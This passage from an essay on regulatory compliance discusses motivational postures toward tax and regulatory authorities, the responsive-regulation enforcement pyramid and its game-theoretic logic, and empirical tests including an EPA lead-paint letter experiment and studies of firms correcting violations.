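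Someone can hold both commitment and resistance. A shopkeeper can believe that everyone should pay tax and also that the tax office bullies small businesses. In *Defiance in Taxation and Governance*, Braithwaite (2009) calls this resistant defiance. It is opposition to how an authority uses its power, and it would end if the authority behaved better. Dismissive defiance is deeper, because people reject the authority's right to make any demands. It includes game playing and disengagement.

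### Evidence that postures change

A survey may find that a shopkeeper is both committed and resistant, but this does not prove that postures change, because the shopkeeper might hold both for life. To show change, researchers need to compare people, or firms, in different circumstances.

Braithwaite, Murphy and Reinhart compared 3,253 randomly selected Australian taxpayers with 2,292 who were in conflict with the tax authority. They measured three ways of coping with the threat an authority poses, which lie behind the postures: "thinking morally", "feeling oppressed" and "taking control". All three were stronger in the group in conflict. The stronger moral thinking in that group does not fit the idea that people who clash with an authority lack scruples. The comparison does not show whether the conflict produced these responses or the responses led to the conflict.

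*Defiance in Taxation and Governance* describes a shift in attitude during a 2005 television interview with a Muslim cleric in Australia, after police raids on suspected terrorists. He began by criticising how the government had carried out the raids and stressed that he had never broken an Australian law. As the interviewer pressed him, he moved toward describing injustice as a sickness that could destroy a society. Braithwaite interprets this as a move from objecting to one law to doubting the whole system. The example shows how such a shift can happen, but not how often, since it is a single interview in which the interviewer was pushing.

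The most useful evidence measures what organisations did. *Regulating Aged Care* drew on a project in which inspectors rated how well Australian nursing homes met care standards. *Reintegrative Shaming and Compliance with Regulatory Standards* divided the inspection teams by their attitude to homes that broke the rules. Some believed in reintegrative shaming, which means making clear that the conduct is wrong while still treating the offender as a member of the community in good standing. Others took a stigmatising view of violators, and a third group believed in tolerance and understanding.

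Compliance improved significantly after inspection in homes visited by the reintegrative teams and worsened by about the same amount in homes visited by the stigmatising teams. Homes visited by the tolerant teams fell in between. If each home had a fixed character, its later compliance should not have depended on which team visited.

The teams were not assigned at random, however, and the nursing-home researchers acknowledge that they were unable to run randomised trials of regulatory interventions. A team might have become more hostile because the homes it inspected were in decline. Still, the pattern counts against the idea that fixed shares of homes were bound to comply or to evade. The theory of responsive regulation addresses how an inspector should respond to each posture.

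### Whether hostile people comply less

In the Australian survey, people's postures were only weakly related to the noncompliance they admitted to. As a group, people who voiced resistance to the tax office were not discernibly less compliant than people who did not. Postures may therefore be a poor warning of evasion.

Self-reports may understate the link between attitudes and evasion, because people who conceal income from the tax office have reason to conceal it in a questionnaire too, and the most defiant may lie most. But some of the link's weakness is probably real, because attitudes matter only when people can act on them. A Danish employee who detested the tax authority would still have had little opportunity to underreport her wages, because her employer reported them too.

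Hauptman, Žmuk and Dečman (2024), in *Tax governance in compliance*, also found a modest link in a more recent survey of 390 taxpayers in Slovenia. They measured commitment, capitulation and resistance with six statements, and asked how morally acceptable tax evasion would be in various situations. Defiance, which here meant resistance alone, had a correlation of 0.229 with acceptance of evasion, so the two measures shared about 5 per cent of their variation.

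The link between deference and voluntary compliance was much stronger, at 0.692, but the two questionnaires overlap. The commitment statements concern a moral obligation to pay, and the voluntary compliance statements concern a feeling of responsibility that comes from moral obligation. People who agree with one set will tend to agree with the other, whatever they report on their tax returns.

These answers do not measure conduct, and the sample was not random, because Hauptman and colleagues asked participants to pass on the names of other possible participants. In their review of earlier work, some studies found that defiant people were more inclined to evade, while others found that posture had no significant effect on compliance decisions. One study found that game playing and disengagement affected compliance but commitment, capitulation and resistance did not, which fits Braithwaite's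 view that game playing and disengagement are the deeper forms of defiance.

### From taxpayers to firms

Almost all these figures describe individuals. Applying them to firms would repeat what later writers did with Bowles's motorists, unless there is evidence that firms have postures in the same sense that individuals do.

Studies of nursing homes show that in small organisations, what the person in charge thinks has at least some connection to what the organisation does. Braithwaite and Makkai (1991), in *Testing an Expected Utility Model of Corporate Deterrence*, interviewed the chief executives of 410 homes and compared their answers with the homes' officially recorded compliance. Homes tended to comply better when their executives thought inspectors were likely to detect violations, though support for this was only partial. Executives' beliefs about the likelihood or severity of punishment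 made no difference. Makkai and Braithwaite (1994), in *Dialectics of Corporate Deterrence*, again found partial support for the effect of expected detection, using data on homes inspected between 1988 and 1990.

The nursing-home data are also unusually good. In the Australian project, 96 per cent of the chief executives approached agreed to an interview, compared with the 29 per cent who answered the tax survey. Managers' ratings of their own homes' compliance correlated at 0.88 with inspectors' ratings. Most managers evidently knew how well their homes complied and were willing to admit it. Violations that a home hid from both inspectors and researchers would not show up in the correlation.

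In one such American home, which the researchers visited with inspectors, a doctor and a pharmacist had signed blank medication sheets in advance, and a previous administrator had run the place on a forged licence. When told to write goals into its residents' care plans, the home wrote ones such as "Smoke in room only 3 days a week". The researchers call this ritualism, which means doing what is required with no interest in its purpose. A manager who writes goals like these might sincerely tell an interviewer that she accepts the rules.

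Tan and Braithwaite (2018), in *Motivations for Tax Compliance*, applied the postures to small business taxpayers in New Zealand. These taxpayers could hold more than one posture, cooperating at some times and defying at others, depending on the circumstances. Trust in the authority, and a belief that it was fair, reduced the distance they felt from it. The same pattern appears among individual Australians, which is evidence that running a business does not make people a distinct, more calculating type of taxpayer. But the owner of a small business usually handles its tax affairs, or at least decides how to handle them. Because the owner and the firm are nearly the same person, findings about individuals extend easily to small firms, but for the same reason the study provides little evidence about larger companies.

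In a large company, the person who answers a questionnaire, the person who sets the budget and the person who writes the log may never have met. At a multinational like the three that opened their files to Soltes, the compliance staff might well score high on commitment while a sales manager in another country is paying a bribe. Such a company has no single posture for a survey to measure unless head office imposes one, as the owner of the two confrontational pulp mills did.

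### What posture shares can say about evasion

The shares for the defiant postures cannot be added up to give the share of potential evaders, because the postures overlap. The 7 per cent who were disengaged also cannot be treated as a modern version of Bowles's 5 per cent, because they are a share of only the people who answered, and disengaged people are probably among the least likely to answer a long questionnaire about tax. The share for the whole sample could be anywhere from 2 per cent, if none of the 71 per cent who did not respond were disengaged, to 73 per cent, if all of them were. The true share is surely far from either extreme, but the survey data are not enough to estimate it.

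Even an exact posture share would not be an evasion rate. Game playing is closer to creative compliance than to evasion, since a person who enjoys finding loopholes may declare every one of them on the return. To get from a posture to evasion we also need to know how many people with that posture evade, and how many without it do:

share who evade = (share with the posture × evasion rate among them) + (share without it × evasion rate among them).

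Suppose, using invented evasion rates, that 20 per cent of game players and 5 per cent of other people evade. With 13 per cent of people playing games, the overall rate is 0.13 × 20 + 0.87 × 5, or about 7 per cent. Game players are four times as likely to evade but make up only 37 per cent of evaders, so an inspector who checked only game players would miss most of the evaders.

Posture shares are better evidence about how to interpret hostility. More than half of the Australians who answered the survey were resisters, but at least 85 per cent of them also believed in paying tax, and as a group they were not discernibly less compliant. Learning that taxpayers resent the tax office should therefore barely change our estimate of how likely they are to cheat. Something similar may hold for companies that attack their regulator in the press or lobby against a rule, but the surveys do not include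 large companies. Testing this would require an outside check on conduct, such as random audits of firms whose managers had answered the questions.

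## The enforcement pyramid and how it has been tested

An inspector can learn little from a firm's attitude about whether it will cheat, but must still decide whether to respond to a violation with advice or a fine. In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), the American law professor Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite, the criminologist from the nursing-home research, proposed that regulators start with persuasion, get tougher only if the firm does not cooperate, and relent once it does. Scholars call this theory responsive regulation.

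Responsive regulation combines two older styles of enforcement. Carrigan and Harrington (2015), in *Choices in Regulatory Program Design and Enforcement*, call them legalistic, where inspectors apply the rules strictly and punish breaches, and accommodative, where they advise and negotiate. They note that some people treat "responsive" as another word for "accommodative". That reading leaves out punishment, which the theory requires.

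### Why start with persuasion

Braithwaite and his colleagues interviewed managers and watched inspections in coal mining, the drug industry and nursing homes. Some companies did whatever was most profitable. But profit-making nursing homes often agreed to expensive improvements even where the authorities never prosecuted. Their managers said they agreed because it was the law, or because the inspector was right about what the residents needed. The same person could also behave differently from one day to the next. Over three days, Braithwaite saw that one administrator was by turns caring, dictatorial and careful with money.

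A regulator that punishes first loses the goodwill of managers who wanted to comply, and it spends its budget on litigation. Ayres and Braithwaite note that a highly punitive mining inspectorate will spend more time in court than in mines. Such a regulator also learns less about hazards, since coal mine safety directors and heads of nursing often took a friendly inspector aside to point out a hazard that head office would not pay to fix. But a firm that cares only about profit has no reason to listen to a regulator that only ever persuades.

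### Climbing the pyramid

If an inspector finds that a factory has switched off its filter, he explains the rule and asks the owner to turn the filter on. If it is still off at the next visit, the agency sends a warning letter. If that fails, it imposes a civil fine, then prosecutes, then temporarily closes the plant or suspends its licence, and finally revokes the licence. If the owner turns the filter on at any stage, the agency returns to milder measures and does not hold the past against him. Ayres and Braithwaite offer these steps as an example that might suit pollution, workplace safety or nursing homes. Other fields, such as banking, would need different steps.

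Ayres and Braithwaite drew a similar pyramid for whole industries. An industry starts out free to regulate itself. If it abuses that freedom, the government makes each firm write its own rules, which the government approves and enforces. At the next level, the government writes detailed rules and the regulator decides whether to punish violations. At the top, the government still writes the rules, but punishment is automatic.

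The pyramid has intermediate steps because a regulator cannot credibly threaten a punishment far out of proportion to the offence. If an agency's only real power is to take a television station off the air, it is unlikely to use that power over a minor breach, and the station knows this. Very harsh laws can therefore lead to weak regulation. Langbein and Kerwin had also shown that a firm can gain by holding out and bargaining, even where complying would otherwise pay, as long as delay costs it nothing. The pyramid makes delay costly because each refusal brings a heavier sanction and more frequent inspections.

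### The repeated game

Ayres and Braithwaite took part of their argument from the political scientist John Scholz, who in 1984 described regulation as a prisoner's dilemma. In this game each player does better by turning on the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither turns than if both do. Each cell below shows invented payoffs to the firm and the regulator from one visit.

| | Regulator persuades | Regulator punishes |
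|---|---|---|
| Firm complies | firm 3, regulator 3 | firm 0, regulator 5 |
| Firm violates | firm 5, regulator 0 | firm 1, regulator 1 |

If the two meet only once, the firm gains by violating (5 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0), and the regulator gains by punishing. Both end up with 1, although they could each have had 3.

Over ten visits, the regulator can do better by playing tit for tat, which means persuading at the first visit and then doing whatever the firm did at the previous one. A firm that always complies gets 30 points, and so does the regulator. A firm that always violates gets 5 at the first visit and 1 at each of the other nine, for a total of 14. A firm that violates once and then complies gets 5, then 0 while the regulator punishes it, then 3 at each remaining visit, for a total of 29. A firm can raise its total only by violating at the last visit, if it knows which visit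 that is.

A regulator that always persuades gets no points from a firm that exploits it, and one that always punishes gets only 10, because the firm's best reply is to violate every time. Tit for tat is simple enough for the firm to recognise, and a firm that cannot recognise the rule has no reason to respond to it. Ayres and Braithwaite concede that persuasion fails with a calculating firm the regulator will never meet again, such as a one-time customs offender in a foreign country.

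The game assumes that the regulator always learns what the firm did. If the regulator instead detects each violation with probability d, a violation gains the firm 2 points now and loses it an average of 3d points at the next visit. The firm therefore does better by violating whenever d is below two-thirds. If detection were as poor as it seems to be for securities fraud, where about one case in three comes to light, a firm with these payoffs would cheat.

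A heavier punishment makes up for poor detection. If the firm stood to lose 20 points at the next visit instead of 3, a detection rate of just over 10 per cent would be enough to make it comply. This is the deterrence condition again, with the loss of the regulator's goodwill counted as part of the penalty.

### Why the tip is supposed to keep cases at the base

Ayres and Braithwaite claim that the tougher the sanctions an agency can impose, the less often it will need them. A firm that knows the regulator can revoke its licence has good reason to settle the matter when the inspector first raises it. They argue that persuasion at the base of the pyramid would work less well if the law removed the sanctions at the top.

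Parker (2021), in *From Responsive Regulation to Ecological Compliance*, describes another way escalation is meant to help. When a regulator has tried talking first, people see the later punishment as fairer, so it does less damage to their sense that they ought to obey. The theory therefore expects the same sequence of steps to appeal to both calculation and conscience.

The idea of a powerful agency that rarely uses its power came from a study of 96 Australian regulators. Braithwaite called one group of them "benign big guns". The central bank could take over other banks and the broadcasting regulator could close a station, but the group's core members never or hardly ever used such powers, or even prosecuted. That pattern fits the theory, but it also fits agencies too close to powerful industries to act against them. In *Convergence in Models of Regulatory Strategy*, Braithwaite acknowledges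 that the data could not measure how well the 96 agencies achieved their goals.

### What the width of the pyramid measures

According to the caption in *Responsive Regulation*, the space at each level of the pyramid stands for the share of enforcement activity at that level. Because the base, persuasion, is broad and the tip is tiny, the diagram can be misread as showing that most firms are cooperative and a few are hopeless. It depicts what regulators do, and mainly what Ayres and Braithwaite think they should do.

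A hypothetical agency finds violations at 1,000 firms and talks to all of them. If 900 firms then comply, the agency sends warning letters to the other 100, fines 20, prosecutes 4 and closes 1. Persuasion makes up 1,000 of its 1,125 actions, or 89 per cent. If only 300 firms comply after the talk, the agency sends 700 letters but still has the staff for only 20 fines, 4 prosecutions and 1 closure. Persuasion is then 58 per cent of its actions, so the pyramid still has a wide base and a tiny tip, although most firms did not comply after the talk.

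Enforcement activity almost always forms a pyramid, because every case has to pass through the lower steps before it reaches the higher ones. If an agency never escalated, all its activity would be at the base even if every firm ignored it. The pyramid also leaves out firms that no inspector visited. It therefore cannot show how often firms cooperate or how many resist correction.

Ayres and Braithwaite write that the nursing-home data could not show how frequent the different motives were, or even which was most common. They also doubt that counting is worth attempting, since a company that looks unscrupulous one month may behave responsibly the next. But they do repeat the 20–75–5 rule, which they present as Chester Bowles's conclusion about firms from his work on wartime price controls. The rule is the nearest thing to a base rate in their argument, but it did not come from any count of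 firms, and Coglianese later traced it to remarks about motorists.

### Whether regulators follow the pyramid

Testing the theory requires checking whether any agency behaves as it prescribes. In *Testing responsive regulation in regulatory enforcement*, Nielsen and Parker (2009) asked firms that an Australian agency had investigated how the agency had reacted to them at each stage, and how they had reacted in turn. They then looked for two versions of responsiveness, tit for tat and what they called restorative justice, which relies on dialogue and on repairing the harm.

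Nielsen and Parker found little sign that the agency used tit for tat. Where it did, they found a little evidence that firms' behaviour changed as the theory predicts, but none that their attitudes did. The restorative version had clearer effects, but only on attitudes. The theory expects a single strategy to improve both, and neither version did, though the evidence on tit for tat is thin because the agency used it so little.

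A Dutch study suggests why responsive regulation may be rare in practice. Mascini and Van Wijk (2009), in *Responsive regulation at the Dutch Food and Consumer Product Safety Authority*, observed, interviewed and surveyed food inspectors. The theory assumes that inspectors can work out which enforcement style a firm needs, use it, and control its side effects. The study found problems with all three assumptions. Inspectors chose different styles in comparable cases, and obstacles kept them from applying the most suitable style. Firms also tended to see inspectors as more coercive than the inspectors intended.

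Both findings are a problem for the repeated game, because tit for tat relies on the firm being able to predict how the regulator will answer its next move. A café owner who gets a warning from one inspector and a fine from another for the same dirty kitchen learns only that the response depends on the inspector. If she also hears friendly advice as a threat, she may react as if she were being punished when the inspector thinks he is only advising her. The Dutch result also weakens Nielsen and Parker's measure somewhat, since an agency could follow the pyramid while the firms it investigated saw only a harsh regulator.

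The Australian tax office adopted a version of the pyramid in the late 1990s and also had difficulty applying it. Valerie Braithwaite's *Responsive Regulation and Taxation* (2007) describes visits to small businesses that were supposed to check registration details and build a good relationship. Tax officers did not know whether they should also look for suspicious behaviour. Used-car dealers did not believe the stated reason for the visits, because the government already had the details. The office then acted on suspicions the visits had raised, so what was meant as a friendly first step became part of the enforcement.

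### Whether it works better than the alternatives

*Responsive regulation in practice* (2020), a review from Victoria University of Wellington in New Zealand, is the widest survey of the evidence. According to the researcher's own summary, Regulatory Frontlines' *Responsive regulation (4)*, he started with more than 1,000 journal articles that cite Ayres and Braithwaite's book and selected the 30 that had directly measured how the approach performed. Several covered the same case, which left 24.

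Responsive regulation did better than the alternatives in eight of these cases and worse in six. In the other ten it did about as well, or the result depended heavily on how regulators applied it and what else changed at the same time. A fair coin gives eight or more heads in fourteen tosses about 40 per cent of the time, so this result is hardly evidence of an advantage. Half of the favourable studies gave no figure for the improvement. Many looked at a policy within five years of its introduction, which may be too soon to judge it.

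The review is more useful on when the approach fails. Inspectors without training use their discretion inconsistently. Firms need to know in advance that the regulator will follow through, and a reputation for softness lowers compliance across an industry. Where the rule of law is weak, as in a study of environmental enforcement in China, firms may think they can manipulate a reasonable regulator, so the review advises regulators to be tough early. John Braithwaite takes a more favourable view of the evidence in *responsive regulation*, a page on his website, which cites, among other work, a systematic review of research on deterring corporate crime.

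The most striking success in the Wellington review comes from Florida, where Christian (2017), in *Enhanced enforcement outcomes through a responsive regulation approach to sales tax enforcement*, studied businesses that were already evading sales tax. Officials engaged with these businesses at length and delayed harsher measures as long as the businesses cooperated and tried to comply. Other groups received ordinary deterrence. The responsive approach produced $322.19 in tax assessments for each dollar it cost, compared with $5.21 for deterrence alone.

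That is a ratio of 62 to 1, so large that I suspect the groups or the costs were not fully comparable. The study was a quasi-experiment, meaning the researcher did not assign businesses to the groups at random. Assessments are also amounts the state says a business owes, so they only indirectly measure whether it went on to comply. The result still suggests that some firms caught evading will respond to a regulator that talks before it punishes.

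### Letters to 20,000 contractors

The best-designed test concerns lead paint, which the United States banned in homes in 1978 but which remains in many older buildings. Sanding or scraping it releases toxic dust, so EPA requires contractors who disturb paint in homes, childcare centres and preschools built before 1978 to hold a lead-safe certificate. Contractors apply online and attest that their workers have the right training.

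*Sending a Message* (Short, Toffel and colleagues, 2026) compared the list of certified firms with California's register of licensed contractors. Of the 190,748 contractors in trades likely to be covered, 6,176 (about 3 per cent) held a current certificate. EPA carried out about 1,100 lead-paint inspections a year nationwide, fewer than one for every 200 renovators. Even if every inspection had led to the maximum fine for one violation ($40,576), the expected penalty would have been about $200 a year per renovator.

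EPA could not afford more inspections, so its regional office worked with the researchers to test the effect of sending letters. They drew a sample of 25,000 contractors without a current certificate and randomly divided it into five groups of 5,000. Each group included about 1,150 whose certificates had lapsed. On 17 January 2023, EPA sent letters to four of the groups and nothing to the fifth.

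One group received a basic letter that explained the rule and how to apply, and briefly mentioned the possible penalties. The other three letters each added a passage to this text. In the deterrence letter, EPA told contractors that it gave priority to inspecting firms without a certificate and that many of those inspected ended up paying penalties. In the market letter, it pointed out that the retailer Home Depot hired only certified contractors to renovate older homes. In the moral letter, it described what lead does to children and adults and appealed to the contractor's responsibility for the community's health.

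Within four months, 736 of the 25,000 contractors had become certified, three quarters of them in the first month.

| Letter | Newly certified, of 5,000 | Rate | Rate among those never certified before | Rate among those with a lapsed certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.8% |
| Basic | 200 | 4.0% | 2.2% | 10.0% |
| Deterrence | 238 | 4.8% | 3.3% | 9.6% |
| Moral | 163 | 3.3% | 1.9% | 7.6% |
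| Market | 124 | 2.5% | 1.5% | 5.7% |

The deterrence letter raised the certification rate by 4.6 percentage points compared with no letter, but most of that effect came from receiving any letter from EPA, since the basic letter raised the rate by 3.8 points. The difference between the two letters, 238 certificates against 200, could be chance (p ≈ 0.06). The deterrence letter clearly outperformed the basic one only among contractors who had never held a certificate. Short and colleagues suggest that these contractors had thought they were invisible to EPA, whereas those with a lapsed certificate needed only a reminder.

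The moral letter, which appealed to conscience, and the market letter, which appealed to profit, both did worse than the basic letter. The difference was significant for the market letter among both kinds of contractor, and for the moral letter among those with a lapsed certificate. Short and colleagues wonder whether people who had complied before were offended by the suggestion that they were endangering children.

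### What the 3 per cent figure does and does not cover

More than 95 per cent of the contractors who received even the most effective letter did not get a certificate in the next four months. EPA did not know which of them were breaking the rule, so this figure does not prove that firms ignore their regulators. The 16 licence classes on the list include painters and general builders, but also fencing and fire-protection contractors, many of whom may never touch the paint in an old house and so may not need a certificate.

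The compliance rate depends on how many of the 190,748 contractors did covered work. If half did, and all the certified ones were among them, the rate would be 6.5 per cent. If only a fifth did, it would be 16 per cent. Contractors with a lapsed certificate give a better idea of the rate, because they had presumably done covered work at some point. Across all five groups, about 7 per cent of them renewed within four months. Short and colleagues calculate that if half had stopped doing covered work, the rate among the rest would still be below 14 per cent.

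So compliance with the certification rule was almost certainly very low, and lower than under any of the rules that EPA checked with random inspections. But certification is a paperwork requirement, and it does not show whether a contractor contains the dust carefully. Working without a certificate is a violation, but simply never applying for one is not evasion. Leaving a letter unanswered was not resistance to correction either, because EPA had not found a violation at that firm and ordered it to stop.

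### Objections and the defenders' replies

Short and colleagues present their result as a challenge to scholars who want regulators to keep punishment in the background, and they quote Ayres and Braithwaite recommending this. A defender of the pyramid can answer that the theory expects little from persuasion unless severe penalties back it up, and the lead-paint programme had hardly any. The experiment also compared opening messages without following what happened when the regulator escalated against those who ignored them, which is the pyramid's main subject.

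The reply is fair, but one result still counts against the theory. Ayres and Braithwaite expected a strategy based mostly on punishment to undermine the goodwill of responsible people. The contractors with lapsed certificates were the most likely to have some goodwill, and they renewed at almost the same rate whether or not EPA warned them about inspections. However, the warning was only one sentence, which is a mild threat.

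The market letter's failure is less surprising to the theory's defenders. In *Rewards and Regulation*, John Braithwaite (2002) had argued that rewards work less well in regulation than in markets, and that punishment is the more useful tool.

The claim that persuasion works only when backed by a credible threat is hard to refute, because its defenders can attribute any success to the threat and any failure to the threat not being credible. To test the claim, researchers would have to measure what firms believe about the threat before seeing how they respond. The lead-paint experiment goes some way towards this, because EPA changed what contractors believed about inspections without changing the number of inspections, and the belief alone made a difference among contractors new to the programme.

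Short and colleagues expect the effect to fade once contractors notice that no inspector comes, and they doubt that large companies with legal departments would respond in the same way. Braithwaite had already asked in 1990 how far regulators could bluff their way to an image of invincibility. He has also qualified the claim that a tougher tip is always better, accepting in *Limits on Violence; Limits on Responsive Regulatory Theory* (2014) that violence at the top of a pyramid can be counterproductive.

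Parker describes a more political objection from Tombs and Whyte, who argue that negotiating over enforcement hides a real conflict between what business wants and what the public needs, and notes that other critics see negotiation as an opening for corruption. Ayres and Braithwaite had anticipated that regulators might grow too close to firms, and proposed bringing trade unions or public interest groups into the negotiations to watch both sides. This depends on such groups existing and having time to take part. The Wellington review adds that outsiders tend to report what they can easily see, so they may report a trivial violation and miss a dangerous one.

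The theory also has to account for firms that will not comply under any sanction short of closure. Some inspectors told Braithwaite about nursing-home owners who resented the government's instructions so much that they let it shut them down, but he never met one in his fieldwork. Ayres and Braithwaite included the loss of a licence partly for such owners, whom a fine would not deter. They guessed that there were very few of them, and the inspectors' stories cannot confirm this because they are not a representative sample. A better estimate would come from following all the firms that a regulator has ordered to correct a violation and counting how many refuse.

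## What firms do after being told to correct a violation

Suppose an inspector cites a workshop for a saw with no guard and gives the owner 30 days to fit one. The owner may fit the guard on time or late, or fit it and then relapse by removing it a year later. He may also contest the citation, falsely certify that he fitted the guard, or refuse to fit it.

Firms that conceal a violation or refuse to fix it are resisting correction, but firms that fix it late may not be. An inspector who visited the day after the deadline would see the same unguarded saw whether the owner had asked for more time because a part was on order or had ignored the deadline to save money.

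A violation rate describes what inspectors find when they first arrive. The rates in this section cover only firms already ordered to correct a violation, and they depend on someone checking later whether the firms corrected it.

### What citation classes record

Three of OSHA's citation classes concern how an employer responds to the rules: "failure to abate", "repeated" and "willful". Failure to abate is the closest to resistance. It is mostly a matter of fact, such as whether a saw now has the required guard, but an inspector has to go back to check. In the 2025 fiscal year OSHA carried out 30,273 inspections, down from 34,625 the year before. Campaigns against known hazards accounted for 13,962 of the 2025 inspections, and most of the others followed complaints, injuries or referrals.

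OSHA's summary has no separate line for return visits. If they fall under "other unprogrammed inspections", there were at most 2,659 of them, or 9 per cent of the total. For most employers, then, the main evidence of a repair is probably their own letter certifying it. Any count of failures to abate is a minimum, because it misses employers who lied in the letter and were never checked.

Finding a repeated violation also takes a second inspection, and a company with 200 sites has many more chances to be labeled a repeat violator than a single-site workshop.

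Willful citations depend most on judgement, because an inspector has to infer what the employer knew or cared about. They can also change quickly with enforcement. *Apparent Downward Trend in OSHA Enforcement* (Deffebach, Kapoor and Keller, 2026) summarises a letter from six US senators that cites internal OSHA statistics. Between April and September 2025, willful citations were 42 per cent lower than in the same months of 2024 and inspections were 20 per cent lower, so willful citations per inspection fell by about 28 per cent.

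Employers probably did not become that much more law-abiding in a year. The agency may have visited different workplaces, become more reluctant to use the label, or not yet finished its 2025 cases. The letter's count of 29,229 inspections in six months of 2024 is also hard to reconcile with OSHA's own total of 34,625 for the whole fiscal year, unless the letter includes inspections by state agencies.

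Published figures often combine repeat violations with other classes. Maryland Occupational Safety and Health's *FY 2025 State OSHA Annual Report (SOAR)* gives an average of 5.26 violations per inspection, of which 2.78 (53 per cent) were "serious, willful, or repeat". That share doesn't measure how often employers fail to correct violations, because "serious" describes the danger to workers. It would include a serious violation by an employer who had never been inspected before and fixed everything the same afternoon.

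### Whether an appeal counts

A formal contest should be the easiest response to count, because employers must file it in writing. Contesting becomes resistance only if the firm loses and still continues the violation, but a critic could classify every contest as resistance, because the hazard may remain until the case ends.

Counting appeals as resistance can raise the resistance rate several times over. Suppose, with invented numbers, that inspectors cite 1,000 employers and 80 appeal. Of these, 20 win and 60 lose, and 3 of the losers still make no repair. Another 7 employers accept the citation but never act on it. If appeals do not count, 10 of the 980 employers under a binding order resisted it, or about 1 per cent. If every appeal counts, 87 of the 1,000 resisted, or 8.7 per cent.

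In the Maryland report, more than 95 per cent of violations stood as issued, both before and after any contest, and the rest were withdrawn or reclassified. This suggests that inspectors were seldom shown to be wrong, but it doesn't show how often employers contested violations, since the figure could be the same whether few contested or many contested and lost.

Norway's pollution agency considered prosecution only about once for every 26 inspections that found a violation, which is a rough guide to how often firms refused to correct one. The agency may have considered some of those prosecutions because the offence was serious, not because the firm refused, and the figure leaves out firms that were only late. Still, it fits Nyborg and Telle's report that serious violations seldom persisted in Norway.

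### How long plants stay on the high-priority list

EPA's air pollution records give each plant's status in every quarter, so researchers can follow firms after a violation. *Escalation of Scrutiny* (Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer, 2018) used these records to study 107,705 plants in the seven most polluting industrial sectors from the start of 2007 to September 2013.

Over that period, 88.4 per cent of the plants were never recorded as out of compliance. Another 7.4 per cent were regular violators at some point, and 4.2 per cent became high-priority violators, a status that brings more inspections, higher fines and deadlines for resolving the problem. So about 36 per cent of the plants EPA recorded as violators became high-priority violators.

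A plant could be listed for operating without a required permit, even if it had never ignored a regulator, so the 36 per cent is not the share of plants that resisted. One criterion covered "a chronic or recalcitrant violator", but the published totals do not separate those plants from the rest.

The records contain 36,346 quarters of high-priority status, an average of about eight quarters, or two years, for each plant that was ever on the list. Many stays must have been longer than the records show, since some began before 2007 and others were unfinished in 2013. But some plants may have reached their total in several short stays.

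A plant could leave the list only after resolving every outstanding violation, including minor ones that would never have put it there, so the two years may include time spent correcting more than the serious violation. In the quarter after making a large investment in pollution control, a plant on the list had a 49 per cent chance of returning to compliance, a 26 per cent chance of becoming a regular violator and a 25 per cent chance of staying on the list.

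High-priority violators made such investments in 17.5 per cent of quarters, compared with 4.9 per cent for regular violators. Plants may also have been working to correct violations in other quarters. Blundell and colleagues inferred most investments from codes showing that a problem had been resolved, so a long building project might not appear in their data until it was finished. The data also generally leave out small changes to a plant's processes.

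One Texas refinery corrected its violations only after repeated releases. In 2011 somebody closed a valve that should have been left open, and the resulting leak put the refinery on the high-priority list. When it had another small release in 2012, the fine was double what it would otherwise have been. More releases followed until the company made two investments in pollution control and monitoring, and the refinery came off the list in 2013.

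These figures are reasonably good evidence of how long known violators stayed on the list, but poor evidence of how many plants belonged there, because auditors found that states had left many serious violators out of their reports to EPA. The figures also cannot be extended to the present. EPA narrowed the criteria in 2014, so a shorter list after that would not mean that plants had become more cooperative. EPA also dropped its public "watch list" of high-priority violators that were slow to resolve their violations.

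### What escalation adds

The refinery's fine doubled because of its status. More generally, fines were about 13 times higher for high-priority violators than for regular ones, although pollution damage from their plants was only about 1.7 times higher. Blundell and colleagues wanted to know what this escalation achieved.

In the model, each quarter begins with the regulator deciding whether to inspect a plant. The regulator then records any violations, sets fines and decides the plant's status. A plant that is out of compliance must choose whether to make a large investment that improves its chances of returning to compliance in the next two quarters. If it waits, it avoids the expense for now but can expect more fines and inspections. The cost of investing varies at random from quarter to quarter, to allow for circumstances that the data do not capture.

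Blundell and colleagues estimated EPA's pattern of inspections and fines from the records, without assuming what the agency was trying to achieve. They then estimated the costs that would explain how plants behaved. For the most common type of plant, about 44 per cent of the total, an investment was equivalent to a fine of $450,000, an inspection to one of $37,400, and each quarter on the high-priority list to one of $5,600. For another 17 per cent, investment was equivalent to a much smaller fine, $218,300, and each quarter on the list to a much larger one, $38,500.

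They then changed the fines in the model and let the plants respond. The table shows the long-run results, with fines and damages averaged over all plants.

| | Fines as they were | Same fine for all violators, total fines unchanged | Same fine for all violators, pollution unchanged | Fines doubled for high-priority violators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In compliance | 95.1% | 66.7% | 94.5% | 95.5% |
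| Regular violators | 3.5% | 2.5% | 2.7% | 3.5% |
| High-priority violators | 1.4% | 30.8% | 2.8% | 1.0% |
| Average fine per quarter | $320 | $320 | $1,980 | $360 |
| Pollution damage per quarter | $1.53m | $4.04m | $1.53m | $1.48m |

In one simulation, ending escalation while collecting the same total in fines would raise pollution damage by 164 per cent. In another, keeping pollution at the same level without escalation would require 519 per cent more in fines. Both simulations also removed any burden that the high-priority label itself places on the plant.

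The model assumes that violations arise by chance and that plants differ only in how they respond to them. The estimate is therefore about correction, since escalation doesn't affect whether a valve fails but strongly affects how soon the plant pays to fix it. If plants that held out faced no heavier penalties than other violators, many that now make repairs would apparently leave the problem alone. That supports Ayres and Braithwaite's view that firms settle at the bottom of the enforcement pyramid partly because the penalties are harsher higher up. But doubling the fines for high-priority violators reduced pollution damage by only about 3 per cent, so harsher penalties at the top would have added little in this case.

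The result depends partly on the model's assumption that plants minimise their costs, so it cannot show that conscience plays no part. A manager who repaired a filter because he thought it right would look in the data like one whose repairs were cheap. Only 1.9 per cent of plants belonged to a type that gained slightly from investing even without a penalty, and these plants were also strongly averse to inspections and fines.

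The size of the effect is also uncertain, though its direction is more certain. The standard error on the 30.8 per cent is 14.4 points, so a rough 95 per cent interval runs from about 3 to 59 per cent. The interval for pollution damage runs from about $1.7 million to $6.4 million, which is above the current $1.53 million. The simulations calculate damage from the average pollution of plants in each status today, so 164 per cent would be too high if the plants that joined the high-priority list were cleaner than those already on it.

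In another simulation, violators paid fines equal to the full damage from their extra pollution. Average fines rose to 173 times their current level, yet 3.3 per cent of plants were still out of compliance at any one time, compared with 4.9 per cent now. Accidents still happened in the model, and repairs took time and sometimes failed. An inspector could easily mistake a plant with these problems for one that was refusing to comply.

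### Companies prosecuted more than once

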